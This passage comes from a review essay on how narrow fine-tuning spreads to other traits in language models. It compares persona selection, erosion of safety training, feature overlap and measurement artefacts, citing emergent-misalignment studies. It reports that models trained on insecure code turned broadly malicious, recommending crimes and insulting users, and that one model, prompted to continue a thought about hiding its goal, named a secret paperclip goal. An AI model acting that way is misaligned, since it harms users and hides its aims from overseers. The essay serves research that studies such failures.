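| The model becomes more negative or positive | All bad traits together, or all good ones | No |
| The model loses its trained restraint | Whatever its developer had trained it not to do | To some extent |
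| Features share internal space | Those whose directions happen to overlap, probably different ones in each model | No |
| The measurement creates the cluster | Scores on similar questions, but not behaviour | Possibly |

### Choosing a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the character explanation, though it credits the idea to earlier writers. A language model first learns to predict text. To predict what a politician, a villain or an anonymous forum user will say next, it has to represent what that person is like, so it learns a large repertoire of characters. Later training turns it into a chatbot by refining one of these characters, which the paper calls the Assistant. On this view, every further training example is evidence about the Assistant, so one can predict an example's effect by asking what sort of character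 would give that answer to that question.

Suppose the Assistant might be competent, careless or malicious, and the training examples show it giving users insecure code they didn't ask for. The figures below are invented.

| Character | Weight before training | Chance of writing insecure code | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 95% | 1% | 42% | 2% |
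| Careless | 4% | 20% | 36% | 38% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 22% | 60% |

We get the new weights by multiplying each old weight by the chance that such a character would write the code, then rescaling them to add up to 100 per cent. After two examples, the malicious character has most of the weight, so we would expect the model to also insult people and recommend crimes, though no example mentioned either. If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters supply it about equally often, so the weights stay about the same. That would explain why GPT-4o remained mostly harmless after training on insecure code requested for a security class. According to the persona selection model, fine-tuning has similar effects to this calculation, though it doesn't literally carry it out.

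Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on sentences stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Models also seem to borrow from fiction. When Claude Opus 4 had to continue a reply that began with a thought about hiding its secret goal, it made the goal producing paperclips, a standard example from stories about AI takeover.

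The persona features that OpenAI found in GPT-4o fit this account, because they also respond to villains in ordinary text. According to Marks and colleagues, Anthropic's "evil" vector is partly made up of narrower features, including ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. So malice and conspiracy theories are linked in at least one model, perhaps because villains in fiction conspire. But a feature for conspiracy theories may respond to the topic rather than to belief in the theories, so we can't conclude that an evil model would also believe them.

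Nadaf tested the character explanation against the possibility that the broad change is a by-product, with some of the adjustments that serve the narrow task also happening to affect other behaviour. If the examples are evidence about a character, bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount on one, whereas spreading the examples out should weaken a by-product. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects increased broad misalignment, and neither merging separately trained models nor varying the subjects of harmless examples reproduced the full increase. This favours the character explanation, though all the measurements come from one model with 14 billion parameters.

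Models may also learn the whole bundle for a simpler reason. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that a model can learn to give harmful answers on only one subject if researchers penalise changes to its other answers. Without the penalty, general misalignment fits the training data better than narrow misalignment and is less easily disturbed.

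The results in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) are harder to interpret. The researchers found features for manipulation, sarcasm and similar traits in four open models. Steering with a single feature could make an aligned model misaligned in up to 62 per cent of its answers. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did.

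The persona selection model is consistent with this, since a story about a villain provides little evidence about the Assistant, whereas an answer in the Assistant's place provides a good deal. However, Vetter and colleagues point out that the phrasing of model-written text may also matter, in which case the character portrayed is only part of the cause.

Almost any result can be matched to some character afterwards, which weakens the explanation. Hunter and colleagues trained models to cooperate, and the models became less kind and more willing to help with harm. One could say they had become servile, but nobody predicted this result from human trait correlations. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it fully explains what the language model does.

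### How the characters are arranged

If a model stores many characters, how they are arranged should affect which traits change together. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and swarm, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions to play that role, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

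Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70 per cent of the differences between roles, depending on the model. The most important direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers, evaluators and consultants. It was much the same in all three models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92 between models. The other directions varied more between models.

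The default Assistant lay almost at the professional end of this main direction, but nearer the middle of the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the Assistant. When they repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main direction separated traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm from ones such as flippant, mercurial and bitter.

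An Assistant at the edge of the map can move in few directions except away from the edge. Training a model on any of many different traits could therefore make it both less calm and less careful, even if calmness and carefulness are unrelated to the trained trait. This could explain part of the drift that Hunter and colleagues found, though they did not test this.

Distance from the Assistant isn't enough to predict behaviour, though, because the particular character also matters. Lu and colleagues had models play a role, measured how far they had moved from the Assistant, and then made a harmful request. The distance correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers.

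The arrangement seems to predate the model's training as an assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on the finished assistant's answers and found nearly the same main directions in both versions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both versions were processing the same text. In a more convincing test, the researchers steered base models towards the Assistant and had them complete "My job is to". The completions then described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Much of the Assistant's character apparently comes from helpful professionals in human writing.

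### Losing restraint

A model that becomes rude and reckless may only have lost the training that kept it polite and careful. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this for GPT-4o trained on insecure code. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the replicated model said it would make kindness mandatory and build "empathy centers". It also answered a question about God as though it were Muslim. The original GPT-4o rated the replicated model's answers on religion, and its impressions of a drunk, as far more likely to have been written by a human than the original's own responses.

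*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* concludes that the model had moved back towards a plain predictor of human text, but acknowledges that this doesn't explain why numbers with sinister associations also cause misalignment. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, replied that the paper made the wrong comparison. Models trained on secure code also become less coherent without becoming misaligned, so the question is whether insecure code makes a model more human-like than secure code does.

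*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the finished assistant, and the assistant after training on insecure code. The base and misaligned versions gave similar probabilities to a harmful answer about killing dangerous people, while the assistant gave it a much lower one. But a base model can continue the words of almost any character, so it should give a villain's answer a fairly high probability. A misaligned model that had taken on a villain's character would do the same. The resemblance therefore doesn't show whether training on insecure code eroded the assistant's safety training or gave it a villain's character.

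Giordani also reports that insecure code and the same code requested for teaching produce opposed learning signals in the model. If so, erosion can't be the full explanation, because the user's reason for wanting the code would also matter. But the opposition may be exaggerated, because Giordani subtracted the average signal before comparing the two. If that average covers both datasets, the subtraction itself makes them look opposed. Nadaf compared the same two datasets without subtracting an average and found only a small difference.

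Zhang and colleagues most directly tested whether fine-tuning simply returns a misaligned model to its earlier state. If it does, the misaligned model and its own base version should behave badly on the same questions. They compared the two models' harmlessness scores question by question and found an average correlation of about 0.3, so the base model's scores account for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in the misaligned model's. Average scores usually differed too. They also mention that Betley and colleagues seem to have produced emergent misalignment in a base model, which has no assistant training to undo.

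Another of their results supports the erosion account. They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some, even though good chemistry answers are little evidence of a malicious author. Together with Hunter and colleagues' finding that models drift towards their base versions, this suggests that loss of restraint is a partial cause.

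Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, versions of four models answered moral questions while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o originally chose the ends of the answer scale 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. In a large Qwen model, the activations for different characters also varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code, mainly in the last layers. General knowledge scores didn't fall detectably, so the models had not just become less capable. If a model has fewer ways to make characters differ, their traits could cluster more tightly for that reason alone.

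### Features that share space

A model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. With three features in two dimensions, the best arrangement spreads the directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. The cosine between any two is then −0.5, so strengthening one feature by 1 weakens each of the others by 0.5, regardless of what the features mean.

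Crowding is much less severe in a larger space. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a common size, typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Real activations fill the space unevenly, which makes larger overlaps more likely. Even so, crowding alone is a poor explanation for the cosine of 0.60 that Feng and colleagues found between the vectors for nervousness and carelessness.

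A related problem is more likely to affect persona vectors. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that a direction computed from a limited set of examples can also capture other properties that happen to occur in them. Two traits can then seem connected in the model when they were connected only in the examples.

Interference between crowded features should produce side effects that vary from model to model, because each model packs its features differently. Hunter and colleagues found instead that the side effects in other models best predicted those in a given model, although shared drift and shared training examples inflated the agreement. Interference may explain some side effects unique to one model, but it doesn't easily explain clusters that several models share.

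### Clusters made by the measurement

Some clusters may come mainly from how the traits are scored. Two questionnaires can overlap, so that one tendency raises both scores. For example, a model that has begun to boast will score higher on both narcissism and claims of superintelligence. Judges can also show what psychologists call a halo effect, in which a general impression affects every specific rating. An LLM judge might rate an unpleasant answer as callous, dishonest and manipulative when it is only callous. Agreement between two judges doesn't rule this out, because both may have the same bias. Using separate questions for each trait, as Hunter and colleagues did, reduces the problem, though a nasty tone could still worsen the ratings on every trait.

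Meyer and colleagues' finding that models tend to choose high numbers matters here too, because that tendency can also create a cluster on agree-or-disagree questionnaires. Traits may also move together on a questionnaire without a change in behaviour. Han and colleagues prompted models to be agreeable, then gave them a personality questionnaire and a test of sycophancy in which the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but the models were not significantly more likely to change their answers to match the user's (0.03).

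### Training a model to believe it is incapable

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt so far to separate these explanations, though it does not concern conspiracies. It draws on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate reactions, what they notice, how they explain events and how they cope. If something similar is true of language models, training them on the reactions alone should also change the core belief and its other effects.

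The researchers used six beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs. Words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of replies. They then fine-tuned ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time.

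The researchers tested the models on 96 situations written by clinicians. Each came with six possible replies, one for each belief, and they recorded which reply the model rated as most probable. This design needs no judge, and a tendency to agree can't affect the results because the model has to choose between replies. The main results cover five kinds of question absent from the training examples: general statements about oneself, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events.

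Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time, a rise of 14 to 24 points. The rise appeared in every model and for all five kinds of question. The character explanation predicts this rise, but so do several of the others, so the controls matter more than the rise itself.

Training on neutral replies to the same events did not reproduce the pattern. In all three models tested, training on a belief led the model to choose that belief more often than neutral training did. This is evidence against fine-tuning itself as the cause. The one large effect of neutral training was to raise choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points. Training on the "worthy" replies raised them only 5 to 17 points further, so neutral training could account for much of the apparent success for this belief.

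Wu and colleagues also checked whether the test replies resembled the training text. None appeared in it word for word, and removing the most similar items changed the results by at most 2.2 points in the six models examined. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the size of the rise depended on how much more the matching reply resembled the training text than the other five replies did. The rise was 39 points for the third of items where this difference was largest and 15 points for the third where it was smallest. Overlap therefore enlarged the cluster, but a good part of the cluster remains in the least similar items.

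Loss of restraint explains very little here. The models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1 per cent of the questions used in research on emergent misalignment, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for models trained on harmful advice. They still refused at least 94 per cent of harmful requests. But neutral training made two of the three models less likely to suggest that users in distress seek help, by 33 and 23 percentage points. Training a model to talk like an ordinary person apparently removes some of an assistant's habits, whatever that person believes.

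### Negative in general, or incapable in particular?

A model trained to believe that it is incapable might simply have become more negative in general. To test this, Wu and colleagues calculated how much each of the six replies changed in probability, and tried to predict the changes in one model from those in the other nine. Valence, meaning whether a reply was negative or positive, accounted for 0.30 of the variation. Adding a term for the trained belief raised this to 0.40, and then adding one for its opposite raised it to 0.42. Noise limited the best possible score to about 0.66, so valence alone accounted for nearly half of the predictable variation, and all three terms together for nearly two-thirds.

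The equation with all three terms is approximately:

change = 0.18 × valence + 0.36 × trained belief + 0.17 × opposite belief

Valence is 1 if a reply has the same valence as the trained belief and −1 if it doesn't. The other two terms are 1 for the reply they name and 0 for the rest. After training on "incapable", the predicted changes on a logarithmic scale are:

| Reply | Calculation | Predicted change |
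|---|---|---|
| Incapable | 0.18 + 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Worthless or unlovable | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Capable | −0.18 + 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Worthy or lovable | −0.18 | −0.18 |

All the negative replies gain, as we would expect if the model were more negative overall, but the incapable reply gains three times as much as the others. The specific belief adds only 0.10 to the variation explained because it mainly affects one reply in six, while valence affects them all.

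Wu and colleagues also estimated how much general negativity or positivity contributed to the cluster. They divided the changes in the weights into parts the beliefs shared and a part specific to each belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shared parts alone would have raised choices of the trained belief by 8.9 points, and all the parts together by 23.1. The figures were 6.9 out of 19.4 points in Qwen3-8B and 8.3 out of 17.5 in Gemma-4-E4B. General negativity or positivity thus produced between a third and a half of the cluster, and the particular belief produced the rest.

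The separation failed in one case. Training on "unlovable" raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and choices of "unlovable" by only 9.5. Clinicians who sorted the replies without knowing the intended answers also confused these two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs, so the replies may not have distinguished them clearly.

The equation is also evidence against the idea that interference between crowded features causes the side effects. It predicted changes in a model that wasn't used to fit it, which would be surprising if the side effects depended on how each model happened to pack its features.

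### A belief or a way of talking?

A check on Llama-3.1-8B provides the strongest evidence against Wu and colleagues' interpretation. They measured how likely the model was to give each reply when told only "Say something", and subtracted this from the reply's score in the real situation. The rise of about 22 points shrank to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. So the model had mostly become more likely to produce certain kinds of sentence, whatever the question. That would make the answers to all five kinds of question shift together even without a belief that organises them.

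What the models learned also affected their answers about other people. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the questions to be about a stranger called Jordan, the answers shifted almost as much as answers about the self. A character can feel incapable without thinking everyone else is, so this result fits a general outlook, or a general way of talking, better than a change in the Assistant's view of itself.

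However, the size of the shift depended on how the researchers presented the reactions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of a man called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The sentences were the same each time, so a preference for certain wording can't fully explain the result. Like the failure of villain stories to misalign models, this suggests that text has the strongest effect when the model produces it in its own voice.

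Behaviour is better evidence for a belief. The researchers added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice factual questions. The model trained to feel incapable was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know" as the model trained to feel capable, on questions that both could answer correctly. The phrase appeared in only 4 of the 343 training replies for "incapable". It appeared in 5 of the replies for "worthless", yet training on those had a smaller effect on the same test. Models trained to feel worthless were also less likely to state a need of their own.

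Wu and colleagues predicted in advance which pair of beliefs would have the largest effect on each of these behaviours, and both predictions held in all five sets of models. Several other measures, such as confidence and trust, changed with valence regardless of the belief, and one moved against the prediction. The beliefs about being lovable had no clear effect of their own on behaviour. On ordinary rating scales, the models' scores moved in a negative or positive direction but did not distinguish the three pairs, so general negativity would have looked like the whole explanation if the models had been tested only by questionnaire.

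### People mixed their negative beliefs together

Wu and colleagues gave a Chinese version of the test, with 48 situations, to 515 adults. People who chose a belief for one kind of question tended to choose it for others, with an average correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.14 for different beliefs of the same valence. Nearly all of this difference came from positive beliefs. Among negative beliefs, the correlation was only 0.01 higher for the same belief than for a different one.

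In this sample, negative beliefs about the self looked much more like general negativity than they did in the models. Beck's theory predicted the effects of training a model better than it predicted how these people's negative beliefs go together. The theory may still be right about people. Only 55 of the 515 scored above the usual cut-off for depression, so few may have had a strong negative belief of any kind. A person can also feel both worthless and incapable, whereas each model was trained on one belief at a time. Finally, the survey measured static constraint, while the training measured dynamic constraint. A course of therapy that targeted a single belief would be a closer human comparison.

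### Compared with explanations of human belief

Character selection is closest to the latent factor account of human beliefs. The character is a hidden common cause, and training on one trait changes the others by changing the character. But a factor is usually a scale on which everyone has a position, while characters are more like types, each with its own combination of traits. Statisticians call this kind of hidden variable a latent class. The classical music snob that Graham and colleagues created has a mixture of left-leaning and right-leaning opinions, so it is easier to describe as a type than as a point on a scale.

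Wu and colleagues found some support for a common cause. A single pattern, stronger for some kinds of question than for others, described the changes as well as a separate pattern for each kind did. They also found a direction in the activations using only the kind of question they had trained on. In models they had not trained, this direction produced 30 to 60 per cent of the full shift on the other kinds. Either a belief or a preference for certain sentences could produce both results.

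A common cause should also have roughly symmetrical effects. If modest characters are rarely narcissistic, then narcissistic characters are rarely modest, so training on either trait should reduce the other. Hunter and colleagues found very little symmetry after fine-tuning. Drift explains some of the asymmetry, but the result is still evidence against the idea that a model only infers a character and acts it out.

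The network account, in which one belief changes another directly, has two possible counterparts in a model. The first is overlapping features, although these are linked by geometry, whereas beliefs in a human network are supposed to be linked by meaning. The second is reasoning from one belief to the next as the model writes. Such reasoning can't explain Wu and colleagues' main results, because their models only rated replies rather than writing them.

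People and models differ in what keeps their beliefs together. Loyalty to a party or group can hold one of Converse's packages together whether or not its contents make sense. Fear of criticism may do the same for Coppock and Green's elite, and black Americans who knew about the Tuskegee study had a reason to suspect the government again. A model has no party, no friends to disappoint and no experience of a government that lied to it, but it learns from text by people who had all of these. It can therefore learn which opinions go together without being subject to the pressures that joined them.

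This may help explain why opinions spread so much further in models than in people. People who read a persuasive article about tax keep the same friends and party, which tend to hold their other opinions in place. A model trained on 200 answers about economics has no such ties. The lack of ties could also make a model slower to change. If a party reversed its position on trade, its loyal voters would soon have to respond, but a model would keep associating the party with its old position until somebody retrained it or put the news in its prompt.
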